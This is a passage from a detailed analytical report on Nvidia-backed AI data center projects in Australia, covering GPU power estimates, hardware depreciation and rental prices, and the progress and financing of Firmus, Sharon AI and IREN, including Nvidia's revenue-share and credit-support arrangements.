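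Firmus's figure of 170,000 covers Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems as well as Vera, which is a CPU, not a GPU. Firmus calls them all GPUs in its headline but doesn't say in the text how many there are of each product. If many of them are Vera CPUs, the power per actual GPU is higher than 2.1 kW.

Nvidia's example is the most complete of the five because it includes the cooling equipment and the central network. It also assumes the dense MaxLPS layout. If all 1,536 racks were Vera Rubin models on the highest setting, the racks alone would need about 349 MW. Supermicro's unit allows for full power and supporting equipment, which explains most of the gap between 2.4 kW and 4.3 kW.

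The estimate should therefore be 0.5 to 1.1 million GPUs rather than 0.9 to 1.1 million. The upper end requires every hall to use GB300 hardware and the full 2 GW to go to the computers. If 2 GW is the power for entire sites, and building systems take a fifth of it as in Nvidia's 100 MW example, the GB300 estimates fall to just under 0.9 million. Even the lower end amounts to 6,400 Vera Rubin racks, or more than six months of Nvidia's worldwide shipments at the current minimum rate of 1,000 racks a month.

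A site can have fewer GPUs and still do more computing. AI companies measure output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Nvidia says Vera Rubin produces about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). The real gain will vary with the model and the type of work, but even a much smaller one would outweigh the drop in the number of GPUs. Rubin Ultra will distort GPU counts again because each GPU will contain four large pieces of silicon, compared with two in Rubin (heise online, *Kyber Rack*). A GPU count is therefore a poor measure of a site's computing power unless the operator also names the generation.

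### How long the hardware keeps its value

Nvidia also wrote in the September release that DSX helps operators "extend the useful life of their assets" through software updates. An AI cloud company has to recover the price of its GPUs from rent, and a longer useful life gives it more years to do so.

Wear is a minor problem for GPUs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites an American research cluster that each year replaced 0.36% of its A100s, which date from 2020, and 0.82% of its H100s, which date from 2022. The much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interrupted jobs during Meta's training of Llama 3, and a restart fixes most of those.

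Software can get more work out of old hardware. In Nvidia's MaxLPS tests, performance per watt rose by a factor of about 1.5 on GB200 racks, but it also rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 on Vera Rubin racks, so the older product barely narrowed the gap. Nvidia's software changes can also shorten a chip's useful life. In August 2025 the company dropped its eight-year-old Volta generation from the new version of CUDA, the programming platform that most AI software for its GPUs depends on. Volta chips still work, but they can't run the newest software.

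Investors disagree about how long GPUs can keep earning rent. In November 2025, the American investor Michael Burry estimated that the biggest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by US$176 billion between 2026 and 2028, because they spread the cost of GPUs over five or six years while Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100 GPUs sold six years earlier were still fully in use. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* adds that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029.

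Both have a point, because a busy GPU can still rent for far less than it used to. Amazon charged US$4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli finds prices of US$1.02 to US$1.58 now, a fall of about 18% a year. Power and space cost around US$0.40 an hour, so owners still make money on the chip. H100 rents fell faster at first, from over US$8 an hour in mid-2023 to US$1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025, then recovered to US$2.35 by March 2026.

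The recovery is the best evidence against Burry, but software probably had little to do with it. H100 rent rose 22% in a month to US$3.28 an hour in early September, which *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes to a shortage of newer chips. By mid-October, one index of actual transactions was back at US$2.74, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). With prices this volatile, a lender can infer very little from them about 2030.

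Ornn, which publishes GPU rental prices, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the share of listed A100s with a customer rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026. It argues that freely available AI models give old chips plenty of suitable work, but concedes that it hasn't proved this caused the rise. However, its estimates for the B300, the closest match to the GPUs in a GB300 rack, imply that rent in the fourth and fifth years of a contract will average only 43% of the current one-month price. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody can trade at those prices.

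Limited power could either keep older chips in use or speed up their replacement. Old halls can't take new racks without major work, which helps to keep A100s running. In a modern hall with no spare power, old racks use electricity that could bring in more revenue if it ran newer ones. In early September a B200, from the Blackwell generation, rented for US$6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. But it draws 1,000 watts, against up to 700 for the H100, so it earned only about 44% more per watt. That is hardly enough to justify scrapping a paid-off H100. A tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt might justify it if token prices stayed close to today's.

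Six years of use looks realistic for GB300s that enter service in Australia in 2027, but they seem unlikely to rent at their initial price for that long. Unless the chip shortage lasts, an operator would be wise to plan for rental prices to fall at least as fast as the A100's did.

### Depending on one supplier

Nvidia decides what its GPUs cost, who gets them first and when a better model arrives. A company that buys GB300s in 2027 will compete for customers with companies that have Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

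Switching away from Nvidia is possible but expensive. AMD and Google design rival AI chips, and the most popular programming frameworks run on those chips. But customers still have to test and often adapt code they wrote for CUDA, and the NVLink equipment in the racks is useless with another maker's chips. DSX could extend customers' dependence on Nvidia from the computers to the systems that control power and cooling. Its open-source parts reduce that risk, though Nvidia wrote them mainly for its own hardware.

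In return, operators get a product that customers already want. People who rent GPUs by the hour usually have software that runs on Nvidia, so an operator can more easily find a new tenant if the first one leaves. The designs also help companies that have never built an AI data center, as Tom's Hardware noted when Nvidia introduced them. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn now offer a container with seven Vera Rubin racks. According to 박, Nvidia says the container can be running on a prepared site in as little as 14 days, compared with about six months for the usual method.

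Using DSX does not guarantee that an operator will run it well. Nvidia awards "Exemplar Cloud" status to partners whose services meet its standards for performance and reliability. In its post on AI clouds worldwide, Nvidia listed six holders, none of which was among the eight companies in the Australian plan.

The AI cloud companies depend on Nvidia more than the data center companies do. CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk own buildings with power and liquid cooling, which other makers' AI systems also need. If Nvidia lost its lead, these three could lease the same halls to someone else after some refitting, but whoever owns the GPUs would be left with them.

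## The cloud companies that buy the chips

Of the five partners that rent out computing, Firmus, Sharon AI and IREN have announced the large projects but have built very little of them in Australia. As of December 2026, their only large site that appears to be running there is a Firmus installation of about 42 MW in Melbourne.

### Firmus: one project name, two first stages

Firmus began in 2019 as a supplier of cooling technology to bitcoin miners. It bought a site on Killafaddy Road in Launceston, in northern Tasmania, and in 2020 contracted for 20 MW of power there to run a research facility. It now builds AI data centers under the name Project Southgate. Press accounts disagree about where the project's first A$4.5 billion is going.

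The confusion probably arises because the name Southgate came to cover a larger project. In September 2025, Southgate was a single Tasmanian campus with 36,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Firmus Technologies raises $330m for renewable-powered 'AI factory'* (Pollock, 2025). A month later, Firmus announced Southgate again, with CDC and Nvidia, as a national program. *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (Wright, 2025) reported that the A$4.5 billion would pay for 150 MW at two sites, in Melbourne and Tasmania, both expected online by April 2026. The program could then grow to 1.6 GW and A$73.3 billion by 2028.

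Other reports assign all A$4.5 billion to one site. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Expands AI Empire Down Under* and the business news site Verdict put it in Melbourne, in nearly identical wording that presumably comes from Firmus. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO* (2026) puts it in Launceston.

The power and GPU figures are easy to reconcile, because the two sites add up to the totals that Firmus gave for the first stage:

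| | Melbourne | Launceston | Sum | Firmus's first-stage total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 18,500 | 36,000 | 54,500 | 54,000 |
| Power | 42 MW | Up to 104 MW | 146 MW | 150 MW |

The 150 MW clearly refers to both sites, although their individual power figures match it less closely than they appear to. Launceston's 104 MW is the most the whole site may draw, while Melbourne's 42 MW seems to cover only the computers.

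It is less clear which site the A$4.5 billion covers. It was worth about US$2.9 billion in October 2025, or US$157,000 for each of Melbourne's 18,500 GPUs, including a share of the building and equipment. *Southgate Melbourne* (2026), a site profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates the capital cost there at only US$1.6 billion, or US$87,000 per GPU. Dividing the A$4.5 billion across both sites gives US$54,000 per GPU, which looks too low. Dividing it across Launceston's 36,000 GPUs alone gives US$81,000.

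Firmus's co-chief executive, Oliver Curtis, told a Tasmanian parliamentary committee on 11 May 2026 that the investment in Launceston was about US$3 billion, according to the transcript (Parliament of Tasmania, 2026). The Next Web's version therefore fits the figures better, even though the other one seems to follow Firmus's own announcement. Firmus may have counted costs in Melbourne that Epoch AI left out, such as several years of rent.

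### Melbourne missed its April date

Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a global technology company, which Firmus did not name, contracted for the Melbourne site's roughly 18,400 GB300 GPUs. A US$10 billion loan pays for hardware at that site first, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus on the loan. Firmus therefore missed the deadline despite already having a customer and money for the GPUs.

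Curtis told the committee on 11 May that Firmus was "just handing over" its Victorian project to a customer. Epoch AI has a satellite image from the same day that shows 53 cooling units on the roof, up from 30 in October 2025 and more than enough for the GPUs. Construction did not look quite complete, so Epoch AI allowed another three months and marked the site as operational from 9 August.

That August date is a forecast. Epoch AI last updated the profile two days before it, and the newest image it had was from May, so the handover could have finished sooner. Firmus was at least a few weeks late, and more than three months late if Epoch AI's date is right.

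The Melbourne site was probably running by September. That month, Dina (2026) reported in *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* that two of Firmus's seven AI factories were operating, but did not name them. Nvidia says Firmus has also installed AI hardware in Singapore with the data center company ST Telemedia, so the two are most likely Singapore and Melbourne. Epoch AI estimates that the Melbourne GPUs have the computing power of about 46,000 H100s.

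### Launceston is due in early 2027

Launceston should have roughly twice as many GPUs as Melbourne, and Firmus is building the site itself. Curtis compared an ordinary data center to a hotel, which has to suit guests the owner doesn't know in advance. Firmus builds what he calls a factory. The company owns the land, the building and the computers, and designs the building around one type of machine.

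As an example, he said the Melbourne building has 60,000 square meters of floor space on four levels for 42 MW, while Launceston needs 7,800 square meters for the same power. This comparison makes Launceston look more space-efficient than it is. Epoch AI treats Southgate as only one part of the Melbourne building, and the roof had room for many more cooling units in October 2025, so the building can probably support well over 42 MW. A single-story factory also puts some equipment on the surrounding land, while a city building has to fit that equipment inside or on its roof.

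In May, workers at Launceston were still pouring concrete slabs. Curtis expected them to finish construction around November 2026, weather permitting, and the computers to be fully in service in the first quarter of 2027. On that schedule, Launceston would have at most a finished building in December 2026, and no large-scale computing.

Firmus's power contract starts before its computers do. The three-year agreement with Aurora Energy, Tasmania's state-owned electricity retailer, lets Firmus increase its use from August 2026 (Aurora Energy, 2026). The contract first allows 52 MW, then up to 104 MW from November. Firmus will bring the site's two buildings into service one after the other.

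Stocktwits reported in 2025 that Firmus would have all 54,000 GPUs of the first stage by mid-2026, but two-thirds of them are now due in 2027. The first quarter of 2027 is also an ambitious date, because it allows about six months to get from slab to finished building and a few more to install and test some 500 racks. Firmus took longer than planned to finish Melbourne, even though it did not have to start from bare ground there.

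### What remains of the 1.6 gigawatts

Beyond its first stage, Firmus has plans for land it owns elsewhere in Tasmania, at George Town, north of Launceston, and at Wesley Vale on the north-west coast. Curtis put the cost at about US$7 billion for George Town and US$1 billion for Wesley Vale.

| Site | Power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 42 MW | Probably running since about August 2026 |
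| Launceston | Up to 104 MW | Building due in November 2026, computing in early 2027 |
| Wesley Vale, research facility | 26 MW | Approved by the council in November 2026 |
| Wesley Vale, data center | About 50 MW | Request before the planning minister in November 2026 |
| George Town | Just under 300 MW | Application before the council in May 2026 |

*Firmus facility greenlit by council* (2026), a November report from local radio station LAFM, explains that Latrobe Council passed the research facility's application without a vote because of the state's planning rules. Those rules also did not require the council to advertise the project publicly. The facility will run AI work for customers as well as research into replacing diesel generators as backup power, so it is also a small commercial data center.

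Firmus has asked the planning minister to grant "major project" status to the larger Wesley Vale data center. In May, Curtis hoped to begin early works at Wesley Vale and George Town within months, if the approvals came through. Firmus also plans to build a large new substation at George Town and upgrade the existing one at Wesley Vale.

The sites in the table add up to about 520 MW, a third of the 1.6 GW target. The other 1.1 GW would have to come mostly from the mainland, where the list of locations has changed. In November 2025, Firmus' *Capital Raise to Expand Project Southgate Nationally* named Canberra, Sydney and Perth alongside Tasmania and Melbourne. Nvidia's 2026 post about its AI cloud partners lists South Australia and New South Wales but not Canberra or Perth. In May, Curtis spoke of a "stated 3.3 gigawatts", about twice the original target.

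Firmus has also lost the partner that was supposed to help build the national program. On 6 October 2026, CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, revealed that the two companies had abandoned their partnership because they were "misaligned", according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026). Curtis replied that they had agreed to end it "earlier this year". If so, the partnership may already have been over when Nvidia listed both companies in its September announcement. The Melbourne site was nearly complete by May, so the split mainly affects the later stages. CDC had land, grid connections and experience in several of the cities on Firmus's first list.

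Three days after Boorer's remark, Firmus called off a US$5 billion share sale. It had planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds on buying and installing servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia. In May, Curtis had told the committee more than once that Launceston was "fully funded". That is consistent with the spending plan if the Tasmanian share was for George Town or Wesley Vale. If some of it was for Launceston's GPUs, Firmus needs another source of money to meet its date. Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026), a one-sentence item, reports that Firmus's filings with the financial regulator put billions of dollars of its chip orders in doubt, but it does not name the sites.

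Launceston and the Tasmanian extensions also compete with Firmus's projects abroad for money, engineers and GPUs. Dina reported that a contract with OpenAI for two sites in Malaysia had lifted Firmus's contracted capacity above 900 MW, of which Melbourne and Launceston can account for less than 150 MW. Firmus's 360 MW campus in Batam, Indonesia, is due in the same quarter as Launceston, so the company will have to supply both at once. If it has to choose, it will probably put contracted projects in Asia ahead of Australian sites that still lack approval.

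Reaching 1.6 GW by 2028 therefore looks unrealistic. By the end of 2027, Firmus could realistically have the first stage of about 150 MW in Australia, and perhaps the small research facility at Wesley Vale.

### Sharon AI's 68,000 GPUs

Sharon AI has expanded its plans every few months. In June 2026, its 72 MW agreement with Nvidia brought its total capacity to 132 MW, of which customers had contracted 102 MW, according to the technology news site Converge Digest. The company then expected to install more than 55,000 GPUs by mid-2027. In August, *Sharon AI lifts contract value to USD $8.8 billion* (Bacudo, 2026) reported 212 MW of "secured" capacity and plans for more than 64,000 GPUs by mid-2027. Nvidia's September release lists "up to 68,000" GPUs without a date.

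Sharon AI intends to put its 212 MW of secured capacity into use across 2026 and 2027. Between June and August, that capacity rose by 80 MW, or 61%, while the number of planned GPUs rose by only about 9,000, or 16%. At 1.8 to 2.4 kW per GPU, the range for GB300 systems, the added 80 MW would power 33,000 to 44,000 GPUs.

Most of the added space therefore seems to be for GPUs that Sharon AI will install after mid-2027 or has not ordered. Its storage system also suggests this. Bacudo reported that Sharon AI has installed 600 petabytes of storage from the company VAST Data as the basis for infrastructure of about 100,000 GPUs, which is roughly the number of GB300s that 212 MW could run.

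### How much of Sharon AI's capacity is in New Zealand

Sharon AI reports its 212 MW as one total for all its sites, some of which are outside Australia. In July 2026 it signed a five-year, US$1.32 billion contract to supply an unnamed AI lab from New Zealand. It expects revenue from the deal by the second quarter of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*SharonAI сдаст мощности своего ИИ ЦОД Новой Зеландии за $1,32 млрд*, 2026).

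The 132 MW total dates from June, before the New Zealand contract, so probably all or nearly all of that capacity is in Australia. New Zealand's share would then be at most the 80 MW that Sharon AI added afterwards, or 38% of the combined 212 MW.

Contract prices suggest a smaller share. Sharon AI has published the value and GPU count of two other contracts. The Nvidia agreement is worth US$4.9 billion over six years for up to 40,000 GPUs, or about US$20,000 per GPU per year. A smaller customer is paying US$373 million over five years for 2,048 GPUs, or about US$36,000 per GPU per year. At those prices, the New Zealand contract would pay for roughly 7,000 to 13,000 GPUs, which would need 13 to 31 MW.

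That is 11% to 19% of the planned 68,000 GPUs. The estimate assumes similar hardware and terms, and Sharon AI may sign more customers in New Zealand. But the estimate is consistent with the increase of about 9,000 GPUs between June and August, much of which could be for this one contract. By this estimate, Australia would get at least 55,000 GPUs if Sharon AI installs all 68,000.

### From US$1.9 million a quarter to billions

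Sharon AI earned US$1.9 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. That is a tiny fraction of the US$8.8 billion that customers have committed to pay over the full terms of its contracts. If all the revenue came from renting out GPUs at the prices in those two contracts, between 200 and 370 GPUs were in use. Older GPUs rent for less, so the true number may be higher, but it is still likely to be around 1% of the planned 68,000, or less.

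The plan could still succeed despite the low starting point. Most of the contracts were only months old, and an AI cloud company's revenue jumps when a large cluster goes into service. Sharon AI told investors to expect a big increase from the third quarter of 2026 onward. It had US$1.9 billion in cash at the end of June, and it has sold its Texas data center project so it can concentrate on Australia and New Zealand.

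Sharon AI has never done anything on this scale. To reach 64,000 GPUs by mid-2027, it has to install almost 900 racks in the ten or eleven months after its August report, or more than 80 a month. Each rack needs a place in a finished hall, so Sharon AI would be delayed if a building owner fell behind schedule.

After the racks are installed, a customer normally tests and accepts the new cluster before paying, because one bad cable or faulty GPU can interrupt a job that runs on thousands of GPUs. Sean (2026) wrote in *What Does Sharon AI Do?* that Sharon AI was stuck at this step in November. GPUs awaiting acceptance use power for testing but bring in no rent. Until customers sign off, Sharon AI's count of installed GPUs will make its progress look better than its revenue does.

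### IREN's campus at Bundey

IREN has the largest single site in Nvidia's plan but has made the least physical progress. On 3 June 2026, the company announced its first Australian project, an 800 MW campus at Bundey, South Australia, about 126 km north-east of Adelaide (IREN, 2026).

At that point, IREN had a signed agreement to connect to the high-voltage grid. The agreement gives IREN four 330,000-volt "feeder exits" at the network company's substation. A feeder exit is the equipment position where a power line leaves a substation for a customer or another part of the grid. At full load, each would carry 200 MW. If one line failed, the other three would each have to carry 267 MW to keep the whole campus running.

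IREN expects these connections to support the full 800 MW without upgrades to the wider network, which would spare it the long wait for new transmission lines. The remote location also helps, because land is plentiful and there are few neighbors to object. IREN says undersea cables link the area to Singapore, Indonesia, South Korea and Japan.

But IREN still has to meet the conditions of the connection agreement and obtain regulatory approvals. It did not list them in the announcement, but its standard warning to investors mentions planning, environmental and grid approvals, and grid studies. The state government is unlikely to be an obstacle, as Premier Peter Malinauskas welcomed the project and called his government "unashamed pro-jobs and pro-business". IREN plans to order equipment and start early works while it waits.

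IREN and its law firm, Allens, both say first power should arrive at Bundey "from 2028". Neither gives a completion date, and 800 MW is the planned maximum. A campus of that size usually opens one building at a time, so the power available in 2028 may be a small part of the total. IREN did not announce a customer or a GPU order for Bundey. By the time it can run computers there, it will probably be buying Nvidia's Rubin Ultra or a later chip.

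Bundey therefore cannot contribute any powered capacity by the end of 2027, even if everything goes to plan. At best, IREN could have some finished buildings without electricity. Nvidia still quoted the 800 MW when it announced its 2027 target.

### IREN's record in North America

IREN is better prepared for a large project than a newcomer, because it already builds and runs data centers in North America. Its most important test there is a contract to supply AI computing to Microsoft, and that contract is running slightly late.

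In November 2026, IREN postponed its target of more than US$4 billion in contracted annualized revenue from the end of the year to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest. *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a report on the company's earnings call by the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes the delay to a network design change that Microsoft requested. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said Microsoft wanted the upgrade to serve the newest AI models. He said the extra cost was insignificant and IREN would pay no penalties.

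A delay of one or two months is minor for a project of this size, and IREN's explanation is plausible. IREN has an obvious interest in attributing the delay to Microsoft, but a customer that wants a more advanced network is not trying to leave. Microsoft made its request when IREN was weeks away from its target, which shows that a late design change can delay even a site that has power, buildings and a customer.

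IREN's record is a weaker guide to Bundey's main risks, because the company has not taken a project through South Australia's planning system or connected a large load to the state's grid. Whether the campus gets power in 2028 will depend more on those steps than on IREN's ability to install GPUs.

### ResetData and Megaport

The two smaller cloud partners are difficult to assess because Nvidia's release describes what they sell but gives no capacity in megawatts or number of GPUs for them.

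ResetData promises customers that their data will stay in Australia, so it has to serve them from computers there. Its users already include the ProCan researchers. Nvidia wrote that ResetData "is building" infrastructure but did not say how much the company plans to add or when.

Megaport is an Australian-founded company with a worldwide network. Its subsidiary Latitude.sh rents out computing close to users, which calls for many smaller installations in different countries rather than one huge campus. Chief executive Michael Reid spoke of helping Australian organizations to "build and deploy AI locally, and scale globally", so some of the hardware should be in Australia, but a total for Latitude.sh would also include hardware in other countries.

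Both companies may be useful to Australian customers who need tens or hundreds of GPUs rather than a cluster of 18,000. They are unlikely to contribute much to a 2 GW target. A thousand GB300s need about 2 MW, so even 10,000 GPUs at each company would add about 40 MW in total, roughly the size of Firmus's Melbourne site.

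## How the build is paid for and what risk Nvidia carries

A data center owner such as CDC can borrow against land, buildings and long leases to customers with good credit. AI cloud companies find it harder to borrow because their main asset is GPUs, which lose value every year, and many of their customers are startups. Sharon AI earned US$1.9 million in the quarter in which it agreed to install up to 40,000 GPUs. Since mid-2026, Nvidia has taken on part of the risk for some of these companies, so it can now lose money if nobody rents the chips it has sold.

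### Revenue share and credit support

Nvidia named Sharon AI and Firmus among the first companies to use the new model. The model combines Nvidia's share of the rent with credit support, in which Nvidia promises to pay or to take capacity so that the smaller company can borrow or sign a lease.

Nvidia designed the model for young AI businesses such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI. These companies need a lot of computing, but lenders doubt that they will still be paying for it in five years. Nvidia says even their long-term commitments were "insufficient to unlock financing for compute". Nvidia's own promise lets the lender rely on a much richer company.

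The money moves in five steps:

1. A lender makes a loan to the AI cloud company, which adds money from its shareholders.
2. The company buys Nvidia hardware, often through a server maker, and installs it in a hall that it owns or rents. Nvidia earns the sale price.
3. Customers rent the GPUs, and the company uses the rent to pay for power, space and the loan.
4. Nvidia receives its share of the rent.
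5. If too few customers come, Nvidia pays for unused capacity, up to an agreed limit.

In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) explains the last two steps in more detail. Nvidia commits to buying cloud services from the AI cloud company. The company can stop serving Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers, or Nvidia's own researchers, use the capacity. Nvidia receives a share of other customers' rent only "if certain criteria are met", and it does not disclose the criteria or the percentage.

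In financial terms, the AI cloud company has a put option, the right to sell something at a set price even if the market price has fallen. The company keeps most of the gain when rents are high, while Nvidia bears much of the loss when they are low.

The promise helps only if there is working capacity for Nvidia to buy. If a hall opens a year late or a cluster fails its tests, the AI cloud company still owes its lender money. GPUs outside the agreement have no minimum price. If the company defaults on loans for those GPUs, the lender can usually seize them, but it would probably be selling them while many other owners were trying to sell theirs.

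### The minimum price in Sharon AI's agreement

Sharon AI's agreement with Nvidia runs for six years and is worth up to US$4.88 billion, according to Sharon AI's 12 June 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sharon AI reserves capacity for Nvidia but may sell it to others. The capacity starts in phases that all end on the same date. The agreement also includes termination rights, which matter to a lender as much as the price does because Nvidia's promise can support a loan only while the agreement lasts.

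If 40,000 GPUs ran continuously for six years, they would provide about 2.1 billion GPU-hours. Dividing US$4.88 billion by that number gives US$2.32 per GPU-hour.

The true rate is probably higher, because the later phases will run for less than six years. If the average GPU is in service for five years, the rate is US$2.79. Sharon AI may also install fewer than 40,000 GPUs, and the price may include storage and support.

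Because of the shared end date, delays would reduce Sharon AI's guaranteed income. Nvidia's commitment averages US$68 million a month at its maximum value, so Sharon AI would lose roughly that much if every GPU started a month late and the end date stayed the same.

US$2.32 per GPU-hour is low compared with what other customers pay. Sharon AI's US$373 million contract for 2,048 GPUs works out at US$4.16 per GPU-hour over five years. A B200, which is closely related to the GPUs in a GB300 rack, rented for US$6.75 an hour in early September, though chips were scarce then. If rents fell by 18% a year, as they did for the older A100, a GPU that started at US$6.75 would reach US$2.32 in its sixth year, and one that started at US$4.16 would reach it after about three years. Nvidia may therefore pay little at first and much more towards the end.

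Nvidia's minimum would roughly cover Sharon AI's loan repayments and electricity if its costs are similar to those at Firmus's Melbourne site. Epoch AI's cost estimate for that site comes to US$87,000 per GPU, including a share of the building. Borrowing that amount for six years at 7% interest would cost about US$18,300 a year, and electricity at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would bring the total to about US$20,400. The minimum would bring in US$20,300 a year. At 10% interest, it would fall short by about US$1,700 per GPU each year.

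The table applies these assumptions to all 40,000 GPUs. Customers pay US$4.16 an hour for each GPU they rent, Nvidia pays US$2.32 an hour for each GPU without a customer, and the loan and electricity together cost US$0.81 billion a year.

| GPUs with customers | Customers pay per year | Nvidia pays per year | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | US$1.46 billion | Nothing | US$1.46 billion, less Nvidia's share |
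| Half | US$0.73 billion | US$0.41 billion | US$1.14 billion, less Nvidia's share |
| None | Nothing | US$0.81 billion | US$0.81 billion |

Without Nvidia's support, a half-empty cluster would not earn enough to cover its loan payments and electricity. With that support, even an empty cluster could roughly cover both, though Sharon AI would have nothing left for staff, repairs or shareholders. The middle row is somewhat optimistic, because rents would probably fall if half the GPUs had no customers.

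If the cluster had no customers, Nvidia would pay about US$122,000 per GPU over six years, more than the estimated combined cost of the GPU and its share of the building. Nvidia would spend more renting the chips back than it received for selling them. It could use the computing for its own research, for which it already rents a lot of capacity.

Sharon AI announced in June that it had contracted 102 MW of its 132 MW to "end customers". The 102 MW equals the 72 MW in the Nvidia agreement plus 30 MW, so Sharon AI may have counted Nvidia as an end customer. If it didn't, other customers had already contracted for at least 42 MW of the capacity that Nvidia supports.

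In August, Sharon AI reported contracts worth US$8.8 billion. That total probably includes the Nvidia agreement. If so, 55% of Sharon AI's contracted income comes from Nvidia, its main supplier.

### Firmus's larger agreement in Indonesia

Firmus uses the same model for its campus in Batam, which Singapore-based DayOne is helping to develop. Nvidia's partnership with Firmus runs through 2034, but Firmus forecasts income only for the first six years, the same length as Sharon AI's agreement.

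| | Sharon AI, Australia | Firmus, Batam |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 72 MW | 360 MW |
| Hardware | Up to 40,000 GPUs | Up to 170,000 accelerators |
| Six-year income | Up to US$4.88 billion | US$25 billion to US$30 billion |
| Income per megawatt | US$68 million | US$69 million to US$83 million |
| Income per unit per hour | US$2.32 | US$2.80 to US$3.36 |

The hourly rate in the last row is calculated as if every unit ran for all six years. Firmus will receive its hardware over 2027 and 2028, so the real rate should be higher. The Batam hardware also includes newer and different chips, so income per megawatt is the fairer comparison.

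Firmus expects the US$25 billion to US$30 billion from "committed offtake agreements", contracts in which a customer promises to take capacity. It does not name the customers, but Nvidia may be the largest. At the end of July, Nvidia had promised to take US$36 billion of capacity from all AI cloud companies combined. Subtracting Sharon AI's US$4.88 billion leaves about US$31 billion, just enough to cover the top of Firmus's range. The similar income per megawatt also fits with Nvidia being the largest customer.

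Nvidia's commitment shrinks when other customers use the capacity, which happens after they sign contracts. Firmus could therefore have contracts with independent customers for GPUs that Nvidia remains responsible for until they are in use. Other AI cloud companies may also account for part of the US$31 billion.

Heavy losses on the Batam deal in Indonesia would also make it harder for Firmus to raise money for its Australian sites, even if each site has its own loan.

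### Loans, share sales and a failed listing

Firmus's largest source of money is a US$10 billion debt facility led by Blackstone, which co-owns AirTrunk. Firmus also raised US$505 million by selling shares to investors including Nvidia. Even counting its earlier share sales, Firmus can borrow far more than it has raised from shareholders. Lenders usually want more shareholders' money in a company whose assets lose value quickly, because shareholders take the first losses.

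Firmus had planned to raise the money through a US$5 billion stock market listing, which it canceled in October. trend.at's *Firmus sagt Börsengang in Australien ab* (2026) reports that the listing would have been the second-largest in Australian history. Firmus blamed volatile markets and said it would raise money privately instead. The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026) puts the listing at A$7 billion and reports that investors had questioned the valuation.

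That explanation is more convincing than Firmus's. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that the sale would have valued Firmus at about US$30 billion, but the headline of Dina's September article put the value at only US$10.5 billion. This makes it hard to tell how far apart Firmus and investors were on price. John Pearce, chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, said Firmus had a "compelling story" but not a "compelling valuation". Firmus may still find private investors at a lower price.

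Dina, relaying a report by the American technology publication The Information, wrote that Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus. Even US$500 million would replace only a tenth of what Firmus had planned to raise by listing its shares. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, has talked to the bankers behind the share sale but has not opened an official investigation, according to iTnews' *ASIC talking to bankers over failed Firmus IPO*.

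Sharon AI has had more success with investors. It raised US$125 million when it listed on the Nasdaq in February 2026. It later sold US$350 million of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The American investment firm Oaktree led both deals, the first jointly with Two Seas Capital. Sharon AI also raised US$1.6 billion, which probably explains most of the US$1.9 billion it held in cash at the end of June.

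That cash would not pay for everything. 40,000 GPUs at US$87,000 each would cost about US$3.5 billion. Sharon AI rents its halls, so its own bill should be lower. But its June plans also included more than 15,000 GPUs outside the Nvidia agreement, and it has since raised its total.

With IREN, by contrast, Nvidia has a right but no obligation to buy up to US$2.1 billion of shares. It would normally buy them only if they were worth more than the agreed price, and IREN receives no cash from the right until Nvidia buys them. The right is probably among the US$4.8 billion of options on listed companies' shares that Nvidia reported in July. Neither the right nor IREN's contract with Microsoft pays for the campus at Bundey.

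Nvidia also wants outside investors to provide much more of the money. It has announced plans for separate financing companies with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Together they aim to raise more than US$500 billion for AI infrastructure worldwide. The plans still needed final agreements, and Nvidia did not set aside an amount for Australia.

### What each total counts

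Reports put Nvidia's exposure at anywhere from US$3.5 billion to more than US$170 billion. The totals differ because each covers a different set of promises, and most are consistent with the company's July filing.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| US$3.5 billion | Guarantees of AI cloud companies' data center leases |
| US$36 billion | Promises to take capacity from AI cloud companies |
| US$20 billion | Leases that Nvidia has signed but expects to pass on to other companies |
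| US$56 billion | The US$36 billion and the US$20 billion together |
| US$105 billion | Guarantees for OpenAI's leases and power at a site in Ohio |
| US$108.5 billion | All guarantees: Ohio plus the US$3.5 billion |
| US$164.5 billion | All of the above, counted once |

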